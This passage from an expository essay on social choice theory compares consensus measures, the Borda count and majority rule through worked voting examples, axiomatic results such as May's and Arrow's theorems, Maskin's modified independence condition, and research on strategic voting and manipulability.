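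However, the test supports Borda and Condorcet in the example with 100 voters and five options, where five rules elect five different winners. The Borda and Condorcet winners, B and C, are acceptable, but the winners under plurality, instant-runoff and two-round voting are not.

The economist Murat Sertel proposed the majoritarian compromise, a rule that varies how many places count as support. An option wins if more than half the voters rank it first. If there is no such option, the rule adds second places, then third places, until at least one option has the support of more than half. If several do, the one with the most support wins. In the 40-35-25 example no option has a majority of first places, but all 100 voters rank C first or second, so C wins. In the 51-49 example A wins on first places, because the rule never lets a compromise option defeat a majority's favourite.

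Emerson (2017), in *To Save Our Species But How Do We Make Collective Decisions?*, gives a profile of 28 voters and seven options in which these measures produce different winners. Option A wins under plurality with seven first places, but eleven voters rank it seventh and the other ten do not rank it at all. It loses under every measure here that looks beyond first places. Emerson suggests that D, E or F may best represent the collective will. The modified Borda count elects D with 104 points, against 101 for E and 97 for F. The majoritarian compromise elects F, which 20 voters put in their top three, compared with 13 for D.

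### Consent from minorities

One kind of consensus requires the consent of each main group. Rankings alone cannot measure it because they do not show whether a voter finds an option acceptable. A count of acceptances is also insufficient because it does not show whether the people who object all belong to one group.

Polis, an online discussion tool run by the Computational Democracy Project, sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote on one another's comments. Its consensus measure, *Group Informed Consensus*, estimates the chance that a random member of each group agrees with a comment as (agreements + 1)/(votes + 2). It then multiplies the groups' estimates together, so strong agreement in one group cannot make up for rejection in another. If everyone in the 51-49 example accepts their top two options, B scores about 0.96, while A scores about 0.02 because the second group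 rejects A entirely.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, based on vetoes. Each voter says how they compare the options and which ones they accept. The result is a set of options with "collective consent", which may be empty or include every option. Choosing among them is a later step.

The simplest test is an approval threshold, which an option passes if enough voters accept it, such as half. Dong and colleagues contrast it with a proportional veto, which builds on work by the economist Hervé Moulin. Under this veto, a group of voters can block an option if none of them accepts it and they all prefer a large enough share of the listed options to it. For a group of *s* out of *n* voters, that share must exceed 1 − *s*/*n*. With 100 voters and three options, any 34 voters who reject an option and rank it last can block it.

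Suppose again that everyone in the 51-49 example accepts their top two options. A and B pass a threshold of one half, with 51 and 100 acceptances. Under the proportional veto only B remains, since the 49 voters who rank A last can block it. If A's supporters accept only A, then only A passes the approval threshold. The proportional veto still leaves only B, even though 51 of the 100 voters now reject it. To block B, those 51 voters would have to prefer more than 49 percent of the options to it, and they prefer only A, one option in three.

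Dong and colleagues therefore propose a compromise, the approval-weighted veto core. It compares the size of the objecting group with the number of voters who accept the option, instead of with the whole electorate. A group can block an option if:

objectors ÷ accepters > 1 − share of the list that all the objectors prefer

Under this test, an option that fewer than half the voters accept never passes. Small minorities keep roughly proportional veto power, and larger ones gain more. With three options, 26 of 100 voters can block an option by ranking it last, even if the other 74 accept it. But it is possible that no option passes. If A's supporters accept only A, the two camps block all three options. Moulin had shown that no rule can give minorities more than proportional veto power and still guarantee a result.

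Tests of these rules used five datasets. In one of them, people ranked four AI-generated answers to ethical questions and could mark any of them as unacceptable. In 50 of the 319 cases, the half-approval threshold admitted an answer that a group could have blocked with less than its proportional share of veto power. The proportional veto admitted an answer that fewer than half the participants accepted in 52 of the 319 cases, and also in all nine surveys about real elections. The approval-weighted version avoided both problems in every case, as its definition guarantees. The tests assume that people report honestly which options they accept, but a group with veto power has an obvious reason to misreport this.

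### Agreement among the voters

All the measures so far apply to a single option. Others describe how similar the voters' rankings are, which changing the voting rule cannot affect.

Kendall's *W* is a standard measure from statistics. It adds up each option's ranks and measures how far these sums spread out, on a scale from 0, when all the sums are equal, to 1, when all the rankings are identical. Borda totals have the same spread as rank sums, so with *D* as the sum of the squared differences between the options' Borda totals and their average:

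*W* = 12*D* ÷ *n*²(*m*³ − *m*)

In the 51-49 example, the totals are 2 above, 49 above and 51 below the average, so *D* is 5,006 and *W* is 0.25. In the 40-35-25 example, *W* is only 0.05.

Average pairwise agreement is easier to interpret. It is the chance that two randomly chosen voters prefer the same option from a randomly chosen pair. This chance is 66 percent in the 51-49 example and 52 percent in the 40-35-25 example. The first figure is higher mainly because all 100 voters prefer B to C, although they are almost evenly split over A.

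A good compromise can exist even when voters agree little. Voters in the 40-35-25 example lack a shared view of A and B, and they agree only slightly more often than they would by chance. Yet C beats both rivals, is nobody's last choice and has a consensus coefficient of 0.75.

A measure of divisiveness can show which options that disagreement is about. *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation* (Colley, Grandi and colleagues, 2023) splits voters by whether they prefer an option to a given rival, takes the gap between the two groups' average scores for the option, and averages that gap over all rivals. If a first place scores 1, a second ½ and a last place 0, A's divisiveness in the 40-35-25 example is 1.00, B's is 0.80 and C's is 0.20. Choosing the least divisive option would be a poor way to pick a winner, however, because an option that everybody ranks last is not divisive.

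In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean used data from Deliberative Polls to test whether discussion brings voters closer together. In these polls, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in moderated groups, and then answers the same questions again.

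The researchers looked at whether the rankings became more "single-peaked", meaning that the options fit on a line, such as from cheap to expensive, and each voter likes options less the further they lie from their favourite in either direction. They did not expect participants to end up wanting the same thing. They measured the largest share of voters whose rankings fit a single line. With three options, a ranking fits if the voter does not put the middle option last. In the village council, putting the footpath in the middle gives the largest share, 9 out of 11 voters. If every ranking fits the same line and the number of voters is odd, majorities cannot form a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner.

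After deliberation, participants' rankings came closer to fitting a single line of options. The change was larger on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. People came closer to a shared view of what the disagreement was about, but they did not generally agree more about what to do.

Deliberation of this kind makes head-to-head voting safer by removing cycles, but it does not guarantee a compromise. In the 51-49 example, all the rankings already fit the line A–B–C, yet the Condorcet winner is A, at one end of the line, because the middle voter is one of A's 51 supporters. Removing cycles therefore leaves open whether a narrow majority should get its favourite.

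### The measures side by side

The table gives the rule that does best on each measure and its winner in each example. The row on vetoes assumes that voters accept their top two options. Instant-runoff, which elects B in the 40-35-25 example, does not maximise any of these measures.

| Measure | Rule that does best on it | 51-49 example | 40-35-25 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest swaps to make the option first on every ballot | Borda count | B | C |
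| Fewest voters who must change their first choice | Plurality voting | A | A |
| Fewest swaps to make all rankings identical | Kemeny rule | A | C |
| Fewest swaps to make the option a Condorcet winner | Dodgson rule | A | C |
| Highest consensus coefficient | Modified Borda count | B | C |
| Fewest voters who rank the option last | Marking every option but the last | B | C |
| Most top-half places minus bottom-half places | Mahajne and Volij's points scale | B | C |
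| Fewest places down the ballot before a majority supports the option | Majoritarian compromise | A | C |
| No group large enough to veto the option | Approval-weighted veto core (elects a set, not always one winner) | B | C |
| Agreement among voters (Kendall's *W*; average pairwise agreement) | None, since it depends only on the profile | 0.25; 66% | 0.05; 52% |

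## Should a majority's favourite always win? The arguments from axioms

A's supporters in the 51-49 example can argue that A should win because a majority chose A. Whether that is enough depends on what majority rule means. In *Is Majority Rule the Best Voting Method?*, the economists Dasgupta and Maskin (2003) quote the political theorist Robert Dahl, who distinguished two senses. In the weak sense, a law needs majority support to pass, while in the strong sense majority support is also enough, so A must win.

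Social choice theorists argue about the strong sense using axioms, which are conditions a voting rule must meet whatever the voters want. A theorem shows which rules, if any, meet a given set of axioms. People can then argue about whether the axioms are reasonable.

### May's theorem for two options

With two options, the case for majority rule is very strong. May's theorem, as Maskin (2025), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, sets it out, rests on three conditions:

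- **Anonymity:** if voters exchange preferences with one another, the result stays the same.
- **Neutrality:** if the options exchange places on every ballot, they exchange places in the result.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if some voters switch from B to A and nobody switches the other way, A does no worse than before, and if A and B were tied, A now wins.

Majority rule is the only rule that meets all three conditions. With 100 voters choosing between A and B, anonymity means that only the totals matter. At 50–50, swapping A and B leaves the totals unchanged, so neutrality requires a tie. If one voter then switches from B to A, positive responsiveness makes A the winner, and further switches to A cannot undo this. A therefore wins with 51 votes or more, and by neutrality the same is true of B.

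Any other rule for two options violates one of the conditions, sometimes for good reason. Maskin mentions company votes, which violate anonymity by weighting shareholders by their stakes, and amendment procedures that violate neutrality by favouring the status quo. Range voting falls outside the theorem because its ballots record more than which option a voter prefers.

### From two options to three

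Two criteria extend majority rule to more than two options. The majority criterion requires a rule to elect any option that more than half the voters rank first. The Condorcet criterion requires it to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. This is more demanding, because a majority's favourite beats every rival head-to-head and is therefore always the Condorcet winner. Plurality and instant-runoff meet the majority criterion but not the Condorcet criterion, and the Borda count meets neither.

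May's conditions cannot settle the choice between these rules, because the Borda count meets all three however many options there are. Critics of the Borda count usually add a condition from the economist Kenneth Arrow, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the group's ranking of A against B may depend only on how each voter ranks A against B. In the 51–49 example, A beats B if C is not on the ballot. Critics call it arbitrary that adding C makes B win the Borda count, although every voter ranks C below B and nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

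But independence is very hard to satisfy. Together with May's three conditions, it makes his argument apply to each pair of options separately, so a majority must decide every pair. In the village council, those majorities form a cycle, which is not a ranking. Arrow proved that much weaker conditions lead to the same problem. With three or more options, no method of turning voters' rankings into a group ranking meets all four of these:

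- **Unrestricted domain:** the method gives a ranking for every possible profile.
- **Pareto principle:** if every voter prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single voter's preferences always prevail.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.**

Almost every rule in use meets the first three, as Maskin points out, and very few meet the fourth.

One response is to keep independence and accept that no rule works for every combination of voters' rankings. In *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2008) compare rules by the domains (sets of rankings that voters might hold) on which they work. To work on a domain, a rule must satisfy the Pareto principle, anonymity, neutrality and independence, which here means that removing a losing option does not change the winner. It must also pick a clear winner except in rare ties. Dasgupta and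 Maskin prove that head-to-head majority rule works on a larger class of domains than essentially any other rule.

One such domain consists of rankings that all fit a single line, where majorities do not form cycles. The Borda count does not work there, because both rankings in the 51-49 example fit the line A–B–C, yet removing C changes the Borda winner from B to A. *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2020) adds the condition that voters gain nothing by misreporting their preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no non-dictatorial rule can meet this condition if voters may hold any ranking of three or more options. On every domain where some rule meets the longer list of conditions, majority rule is the only one that does.

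These results are a good reason to prefer majority rule when voters' rankings have some common structure. They should not trouble someone who thinks independence is the wrong condition to require.

### Maskin's case for counting the gaps

Maskin is now one of these people. He accepts the main purpose of independence, which is to stop similar options from splitting the vote. In the 40-35-25 example, A wins under plurality because B takes first-place votes from C. If B's 35 supporters moved B to the bottom, their ranking would be C, A, B, and C would win with 60 first-place votes, even though nobody had changed their mind about A and C.

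Maskin thinks the 51-49 example is different. C takes no first places from A or B there. The result changes because 49 voters place C between B and A, while A's 51 supporters place nothing between A and B. He treats the number of options between two others as evidence of how strongly a voter prefers one to the other.

He imagines an observer who knows nothing about the options. Each voter has a number for each option, measuring how good it would be for them. The observer has no reason to expect any option to get higher numbers than another, an assumption called exchangeability. If a voter ranks C between A and B, then A and B have that voter's highest and lowest numbers, so the difference between them is the whole range of the three numbers. If the voter ranks C above or below both, the difference is only part of that range. For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average difference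 between A and B is a half when C is ranked between them and a quarter when it is not.

Maskin therefore proposes a modified independence condition. The group's ranking of A and B must be the same in two profiles if every voter:

1. ranks A and B in the same order in both profiles, and
2. places the same number of other options between them in both profiles.

Without the second clause, this would be Arrow's condition. The modified version still rules out plurality and instant-runoff. When B's supporters changed their votes in the 40-35-25 example, they kept C immediately above A on all 35 ballots, yet C moved from behind A to ahead of it under both rules.

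The three rankings in the village council show why this condition leads to the Borda count. Suppose a third of a large electorate ranks A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. If a rule put A above B, we could rename A as B, B as C and C as A, and the profile would look the same. By neutrality and anonymity, the rule would then also have to put B above C and C above A, which is a cycle, so A and B must tie.

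In that tied profile, two-thirds of the voters prefer A to B with nothing in between, and one-third prefer B to A with C in between. Under modified independence, nothing else affects how A and B compare. With these three rankings, A and B therefore tie whenever exactly two-thirds of voters prefer A. By positive responsiveness, A wins the comparison if the share is larger and B wins if it is smaller. The Borda count gives the same result, because each voter who prefers A gives it a one-point lead over B, while each voter who prefers B gives it a two-point lead over A.

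The 51-49 example contains only two of these rankings, (A, B, C) and (B, C, A). Since 51 percent is less than two-thirds, any rule that ranks the options and meets anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and modified independence must put B above A. Someone who thinks A should win has to give up one of those conditions, and modified independence is the obvious one to reject.

To cover every profile, Maskin adds two more conditions. Ranking consistency requires that if separate groups of voters would each produce the same strict ranking, the option at the top must also come top when the groups vote together. Continuity requires, roughly, that the result cannot switch from A to B without passing through a tie. He proves that a continuous rule meets unrestricted domain, modified independence, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and ranking consistency if and only if it is the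 Borda count. Nearly all standard rules meet the other conditions, so modified independence excludes most of the alternatives to Borda.

Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, shows that with three options, ranking consistency is also needed to single out the Borda count, because other rules meet the remaining conditions. Maskin prints one of Gendler's rules, which gives slightly uneven weights to the gaps and can reverse a narrow Borda lead. Suppose 10 voters rank A, C, B, 54 put A immediately above B, and 36 rank B, C, A. The Borda count puts A two points ahead of B, but Gendler's rule puts B ahead. His three-option rules agree with Borda on the council's three rankings, so they also put B above A in the 51-49 example. Gendler (2025), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proves that with four or more options, only the Borda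 count satisfies modified independence, anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto principle.

### Consistency against Condorcet

An older theorem, proved by H. P. Young in 1974, derives the Borda count without assuming anything about how strongly voters feel. Goto and Nakada (2026) explain in *Recursive Borda Aggregation* that Young's proof relies mainly on consistency. In Maskin's version, consistency means that if an option comes top in each of several separate electorates, it must come top when they vote together. This is much stronger than ranking consistency, which applies only when the groups agree on the whole ranking. Young later proved that any rule satisfying consistency, anonymity and neutrality must use a fixed scale of points.

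In Saari's profile of 114 voters, no scale of points elects the Condorcet winner, so no rule can satisfy both consistency and the Condorcet criterion. Under any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner, an option could win in each of two districts but lose when their ballots were combined.

Goto and Nakada study recursive rules that keep Borda's scores but satisfy the Condorcet criterion. These rules remove the options with the weakest Borda scores, recalculate the scores of the others, and repeat. The Baldwin rule removes the lowest scorer each time, while the Nanson rule removes every option at or below the average. A Condorcet winner always scores above average, so it survives every round. In the 51–49 example, the Baldwin rule removes C, and A then beats B by 51–49. The rule uses the gaps in the first round but still elects the majority's favourite. However, Goto and Nakada prove that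 no recursive Borda rule can satisfy full consistency.

### Who chose the list?

Unlike Maskin's observer, who knows nothing about the options, real voters usually know a good deal about them. Suppose B is a footpath and C is the same footpath without lights. The 49 voters who rank B, C, A may put C in the middle because it is almost the same as B. We can then infer very little from C's position about how much they dislike A.

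Suppose someone also lists D, a slightly worse version of A. The 51 voters rank A, D, B, C and the 49 rank B, C, A, D. Each group now ranks one option between A and B, and A wins the Borda count by 202 points to 198. A wins when only A and B are listed, B wins when C is added, and A wins again when D is added. No voter has changed their opinion of A or B, or how strongly they hold it. In this case the gaps between A and B in the rankings measure how many versions of each proposal were listed.

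Maskin has a partial answer. If a society chooses its voting rule long before it knows what it will vote on, it cannot tell which options will have near-duplicates, so exchangeability is a reasonable assumption. This argument supports the Borda count as a general policy, but it is less useful for defending a particular result after everyone has seen the list. It also fails if one side regularly drafts the ballot, even if no one adds options on purpose. Emerson's neutral consensors are therefore part of the case for the Borda count, because the gaps between ranked options are informative only to the extent that the list is fair.

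Modified independence does not prevent this problem. Maskin defines a spoiler as an option that changes the order of two others when some voters move it from the bottom of their ballots to the top. C is nobody's first choice, so it is not a spoiler in his sense, although adding it makes A lose the election.

Another question is whether strength of feeling should count. Under the Borda count, one voter who ranks B two places above A cancels out two voters who rank A one place above B. Maskin's conditions together imply this, though none includes it explicitly. He acknowledges that some people see no place for intensity in political elections, but replies that it is central to much of welfare economics. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) makes a related complaint, that Arrow's condition forces a social planner to ignore valuable context.

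Asking voters for scores would be more direct than inferring intensity from rankings. Maskin objects that nobody can check a stated score, whereas an observer can test a claimed preference for A over B by offering the voter that choice. Voters also have a reason to exaggerate their scores even when there are only two options.

### How large a majority each rule respects

Adding options between B and A lets B's supporters outweigh a larger majority, which is why Borda's threshold rises with the number of options. If a share *x* of the voters rank A first, each of them gives A a lead of at least one point over any rival, while each of the others can give a rival a lead of at most *m* − 1 points. A is certain to win only if:

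*x* > (*m* − 1)(1 − *x*), or *x* > (*m* − 1)/*m*

Kondratev and Nesterov (2019), in *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, give the threshold for any scale of points. If first, second and last places earn *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*ₘ points, it is:

(*s*₁ − *s*ₘ) ÷ [(*s*₁ − *s*ₘ) + (*s*₁ − *s*₂)]

This threshold equals one half only if second place earns no more points than last place, which makes the rule plurality. Under every other points rule, a majority's first choice can lose.

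Plurality protects majorities less well when they agree on a group of options instead of a single favourite, as the 60 voters who rank A last do in the 40-35-25 example. Kondratev and Nesterov calculate how large such a majority must be to guarantee that one of its preferred options wins, however its members rank them and however everyone else votes. With four options, its share of the voters must exceed:

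| Rule | To elect its one favourite | To elect one of its top two | To block its last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two-round voting | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Plurality | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| Black's rule (the Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise the Borda winner) | 50% | 63% | 50% |
| Borda count | 75% | 63% | 50% |
| Proportional veto | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Marking every option but the last | 100% | 100% | 25% |

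Under plurality, a group of voters needs only a bare majority to elect its favourite, but may need three-quarters of the votes to stop the option it likes least. Under Borda, a bare majority can always stop that option, but the group may need three-quarters to elect its favourite. Plurality also requires a party to have two-thirds of the votes to nominate two candidates safely, compared with just over half under instant-runoff.

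Kondratev and Nesterov find that, in every setting they study, instant-runoff gives a majority the most power both to elect an option and to block one. They think the Borda count, Black's rule and the proportional veto protect minorities best, because these rules make it relatively hard to force an option through and relatively easy to block one. They decline to say which balance is right. Their figures describe the worst case, so they show what a majority can guarantee, not how often it loses.

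### Putting a price on each principle

Nitzan and Nitzan (2024), in *Balancing democracy*, try to weigh the two principles against each other. They compare head-to-head majority rule with the Borda count on each pair of options where the two disagree. Suppose a majority prefers A to B, but B has more Borda points. The cost of each rule is:

- **cost of majority rule** = (B's points − A's points) ÷ B's points
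- **cost of Borda** = (voters who prefer A − voters who prefer B) ÷ voters who prefer A

In the 51-49 example, the majority winner's Borda score falls short of the Borda winner's by (149 − 102)/149, or 0.32, while the Borda winner's vote falls short of the majority winner's by (51 − 49)/51, or 0.04. By these measures, ignoring the minority's strength of feeling is much worse than overruling so narrow a majority.

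But this example is not typical of Nitzan and Nitzan's results. They simulated 100,000 profiles for each combination of three to ten options and various numbers of voters, from 3 to 10,001. In their main model, each voter's liking for each option is an independent random number. Majority rule had the lower average cost in every combination, and Borda had the lower cost in at most 42 percent of the profiles where the two rules disagreed. The difference in average cost was tiny in large electorates. With 10,001 voters, it was at most 0.003 in the main model and up to about 0.02 in a second model, which places voters and options in a space.

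The same method also ranks plurality above majority rule, which is harder to accept. This comparison measures intensity by first places instead of Borda points. In the 40-35-25 example, 60 voters prefer C to A, but A has 40 first places and C has 25. Choosing C, as the majority prefers, gives a loss of (40 − 25)/40, or 0.38. Choosing A, the plurality winner, gives a smaller loss of (60 − 40)/60, or 0.33, so the method favours plurality for this pair. But a count of first places doesn't measure how strongly anyone prefers A to C, and it leaves out the preference for C over A among the 35 voters who rank C second and A last.

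The averages in the Borda comparison depend partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Giving three, two and one points instead of two, one and zero never changes the winner, but it reduces the measured loss from majority rule in the 51-49 example from 0.32 to 0.19. This change would make the averages even more favourable to majority rule.

Nitzan and Nitzan give the two principles equal weight and warn against concluding from their results that plurality is better than Borda, because "intensity" means something different in each comparison. They note that Borda does better than plurality when judged on respect for majorities alone. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) judges rules by how much of the voters' total benefit could be lost, in a model where voters' choices are partly random. Borda has much better guarantees than plurality on that standard, as does Copeland's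 rule, which counts head-to-head wins.

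## Strategic voting: what happens to a compromise when voters are not sincere

B wins the Borda count in the 51-49 example because the 51 voters who want A honestly rank B second. If they know roughly how the other 49 will vote, they can elect A by ranking B last.

### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem proves

No reasonable voting rule removes this temptation entirely. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that voters can manipulate any rule that:

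- takes a ranking from each voter and always produces a single winner,
- can elect at least three different options, and
- does not let one voter decide every result alone.

"Manipulate" here means that, in at least one profile, some voter gets a result they prefer by submitting a ranking other than their true one. The theorem assumes that voters may hold any ranking. Gibbard also proved a more general version that covers approval and range ballots, which are not rankings. Under any such rule, a voter's best ballot sometimes depends on how other people vote.

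The theorem shows only that each rule it covers can be manipulated in at least one profile, not which rules are easy to manipulate in practice. Our two standard examples support opposite conclusions. In the 40-35-25 example, plurality elects A, but six of C's supporters could elect B, which they prefer to A, by voting for it. Instant-runoff elects B, but eight of A's supporters could elect C, their second choice, by ranking it first. A would then drop out with 32 first places, and C would beat B 65–35 after A's ballots transferred to it. Under the Borda count, C wins, and no group can gain by voting insincerely.

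In the 51-49 example, plurality and instant-runoff elect A, and the 49 voters who prefer B cannot change that result by voting differently. The Borda winner, however, is vulnerable to strategic voting.

### Burying the compromise

*Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) distinguishes two strategies. "Compromising" means voting for an acceptable option instead of one's favourite to stop a worse one from winning, as C's supporters could under plurality. "Burying" means ranking a strong rival lower than one sincerely would. Compromising can help a widely acceptable option, but burying usually hurts one, because a compromise option relies on second-place rankings.

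If all 51 of A's supporters rank A, C, B, then A wins the Borda count with 102 points to C's 100 and B's 98. At least 48 of them must do this for A to win, because B leads A by 47 points when everyone votes sincerely, and each ballot that moves B to last place takes one point off that lead. Smaller groups can sometimes change the result too. In the village council, two of the playground's five supporters could defeat the footpath by ranking it last.

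Green-Armytage and colleagues point out that even a bare majority can elect its favourite under the Borda count if it knows how everyone else will vote, including when sincere ballots would elect another option. Its members coordinate to match each opposing ballot with its exact reverse, which leaves all the options level, and then use their spare ballots to put their favourite first. Here, 49 ballots reading A, C, B cancel the 49 reading B, C, A, and the last two decide the election. To win however the others vote, a majority has to split its second places evenly between the two rivals and needs more than four-sevenths of the votes, or about 57 percent.

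The minority can retaliate. The 49 cannot rescue B, because they already give it as many points as they can, but they prefer C to A. If they expect the majority to bury B and rank C, B, A in response, C wins with 149 points to A's 102 and B's 49, although all 100 voters sincerely prefer B to C. C would win even if only three of the 49 did this.

| | The 49 vote B, C, A | The 49 vote C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
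| **The 51 vote A, B, C** | B wins | A wins |
| **The 51 vote A, C, B** | A wins | C wins |

In every cell, one camp would do better by changing its votes, so the result depends on which camp better guesses how the other will vote. A's supporters may vote sincerely, because burying B could elect C, their last choice, instead of B, their second.

Burying can also prevent the sincere Condorcet winner from being elected under rules that always elect a Condorcet winner when the ballots show one. Accurate Democracy's *Data on Manipulability* gives an example in which four voters rank A, B, C; four rank B, A, C; and one ranks C, A, B. A is the sincere Condorcet winner. If A's and B's supporters rank each other's favourite last, C beats both by 5–4, although eight of the nine voters like it least. Under instant-runoff, A wins with or without burying because C is eliminated first.

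### McLean's objection

McLean thinks the one overwhelming objection to the Borda count is that voters can manipulate it. When the French Academy of Sciences used Borda's method to elect its members, voters quickly discovered what McLean calls the "most dangerous rival" strategy, and Borda complained that his method was "only for honest men". The voters ranked their favourite's strongest opponent last and put all the other candidates in between, however little they thought of them.

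Many voters can use this strategy without calculating or coordinating, since each only has to know who the main rival is. The Academy, though, was a small body whose members presumably knew one another's views. The story shows that voters can discover the strategy on their own, but it doesn't show how often the strategy changed who was elected.

McLean considers plurality easy to manipulate too. He thinks the single transferable vote, which Northern Ireland uses to elect several members at once, is harder to manipulate than either rule. He therefore opposes Emerson's proposal to replace it with a system based on Borda scores.

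### Short ballots

A's supporters could also leave B off their ballots. Suppose first, second and third places earn 3, 2 and 1 points. If the 51 rank only A and each ballot still gives A 3 points, A wins by 202 to B's 147. Under the modified Borda count, a ballot that ranks only one option gives it 1 point, so B wins by 147 to 100.

This supports Emerson's 2013 argument that giving full points to a lone first preference encourages voters to rank nothing else. He also argued that the modified count is closer to what Borda proposed, since Borda gave one point to the last preference a voter cast.

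But Emerson's modified count encourages voters only to rank more options, not to rank them sincerely, so it does nothing to prevent burying. If the 51 rank A, C, B, A wins with 202 points to C's 200 and B's 198. A also wins if they rank only A and C, in that order, with 151 points to C's 149 and B's 147.

It also penalises voters who have no preferences beyond their first choice. On a ten-option ballot, someone who cares only about A and ranks nothing else gives it a one-point lead over each rival. Filling in the other nine places at random would give A an average lead of five points, and ranking the main rival last would give A a nine-point lead over that rival. The voter therefore has a reason to invent preferences, because the honest ballot helps A least.

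A milder approach treats unranked options as tied and splits the remaining points between them. In the 51-49 example, each of the 51 short ballots would then give 3 points to A and 1.5 each to B and C, and B would still win by 223.5 to 202. Some incentive to leave B off would remain, because a short ballot would give A a lead of 1.5 points over B, compared with 1 point on a sincere full ballot.

*An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) applies five ways of scoring partial ballots to 421 American ranked-choice elections. A majority's favourite rarely or never lost, depending on the variation. But some voters could have gained by shortening their ballots or promoting a compromise candidate in more elections than under instant-runoff.

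### Approvals and grades

Under approval voting, A's supporters can defeat B without misrepresenting their order of preference. B can win only if at least three of them approve it as well as A. If they realise that the contest is between A and B, they have a good reason to approve only A, which then wins by 51 to 49. This is safer than burying B because C cannot get more than 49 approvals, so the minority cannot retaliate.

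McLean suggests majority judgment as an alternative, a method devised by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki. Voters grade each option in words, such as Excellent, Very Good, Good, Acceptable, Poor or Reject, and the option with the highest median grade wins. McLean expects this to favour compromise options as the Borda count does, but with less scope for manipulation. If a voter already grades a rival below its median, lowering that grade further does not change the median, whereas in a Borda count the rival loses another point for each place the voter moves it down the ballot.

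Suppose everyone in our two examples grades their first choice Excellent, their second Good and their last Poor. In the 40-35-25 example, B and C both have a median of Good, and C wins the tie-break because nobody grades it below Good. In the 51-49 example, A wins because its median is Excellent and B's is Good. With these grades, majority judgment elects the compromise only when no option has a majority of top grades.

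If A's supporters also thought B was excellent, B would win, but they could still elect A by giving B a lower grade. McLean argues that majority judgment escapes the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because voters grade options instead of ranking them. It does escape the version about rankings, but Gibbard's more general version still applies. In simulations based on American election ballots and Netflix film ratings, groups of voters could manipulate majority judgment more often than plurality. McLean's case for majority judgment as the safer choice therefore looks weak.

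He also describes a hybrid used by the British Academy, which asks voters to both rank and grade candidates for membership. If the two methods disagree, members settle the matter by discussion. This suits a body whose members can meet and talk, but not a public election.

### Adding options to help one side

Adding similar options can change a Borda result even when everyone votes sincerely, which gives each side a reason to nominate more of them. *The Borda voting system is fatally defective*, by the economist John Quiggin (writing as John Q, 2004), gives an example with 60 Red voters and 40 Blue voters. With one candidate each, Red wins. The Blues then nominate a second candidate, whom everybody likes slightly less than the original Blue. Blue voters rank the original Blue first, the new Blue second and the Red last, while Red voters rank the Red first, the original Blue second and the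 new Blue last. With 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, the original Blue wins by 240 points to the Red's 220.

The Reds can respond by splitting their second places between the two Blue candidates. If the Blue voters all back the same candidate, Red then wins by 220 points to 210. But this response works only if the Reds have more than about 57 percent of the votes. If they have 54 percent, the Blues still win.

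The Reds can also respond by nominating a second candidate, which restores their lead until the Blues nominate a third. John Q concludes that the Borda count is unworkable unless someone restricts who can stand, and that the restriction then acts as a first round of voting. In simulations of eight voting rules from Green-Armytage's 2010 paper (abstract reprinted by Accurate Democracy), the Borda count was also the most vulnerable to candidates who enter a race to change the result.

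The philosopher Michael Dummett (1998), in *The Borda count and agenda manipulation*, accepts that adding a similar option can change the winner, but thinks strategic use of this device is "not greatly to be feared". He still thinks the effect points to a defect in counting every step down a ranking equally, and he proposes two ways to adjust the scores for dissimilarity, which often, but not always, undo the effect.

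The danger is greatest when anyone can nominate candidates freely. Emerson's neutral consensors, who combine similar proposals before the vote, are a reasonable defence in a committee or parliament, as long as both sides trust them.

### How often could manipulation succeed?

Chamberlin, Cohen and Coombs (1984), in *Social choice observed*, used ballots from five presidential elections of the American Psychological Association, with between 11,560 and 15,449 voters each, to calculate the smallest number of voters who could have changed the winner to someone they preferred under each voting rule. Many members had ranked only some of the candidates, so the researchers completed the ballots in two ways, first by filling the gaps evenly and then by following the pattern of fuller ballots with the same first choices. With five elections and two methods, they had ten counts for each rule.

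Under instant-runoff, manipulation was impossible in nine of the ten counts and needed 35 voters in the other. Under the Borda count, it was possible in all ten and needed between 28 and 964 voters. Under plurality, it needed between 1 and 778 voters and was easier than under Borda in six of the ten. These results support McLean's objection if the alternative is instant-runoff, but hardly at all if it is plurality.

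Instant-runoff is difficult to manipulate because ranking a candidate lower cannot hurt them while the voter's higher choices are still in the race. To manipulate the result, a group usually has to rank weak candidates first so that the likely winner is eliminated early, while leaving its own candidate enough support to win.

Green-Armytage and colleagues tested 54 rules on 126,637 three-candidate elections built from Germans' ratings of politicians in surveys from 1977 to 2008. In 98 percent of these elections, no group of voters could have gained by voting insincerely under instant-runoff. The share was 77 percent under plurality, 72 percent under approval voting and 62 percent under Borda. With sincere voting, Borda elected the candidate with the highest total rating 95.4 percent of the time, compared with 94.5 percent for instant-runoff and 90.3 percent for plurality. By that measure,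 Borda's advantage over instant-runoff is much smaller than its added risk of manipulation.

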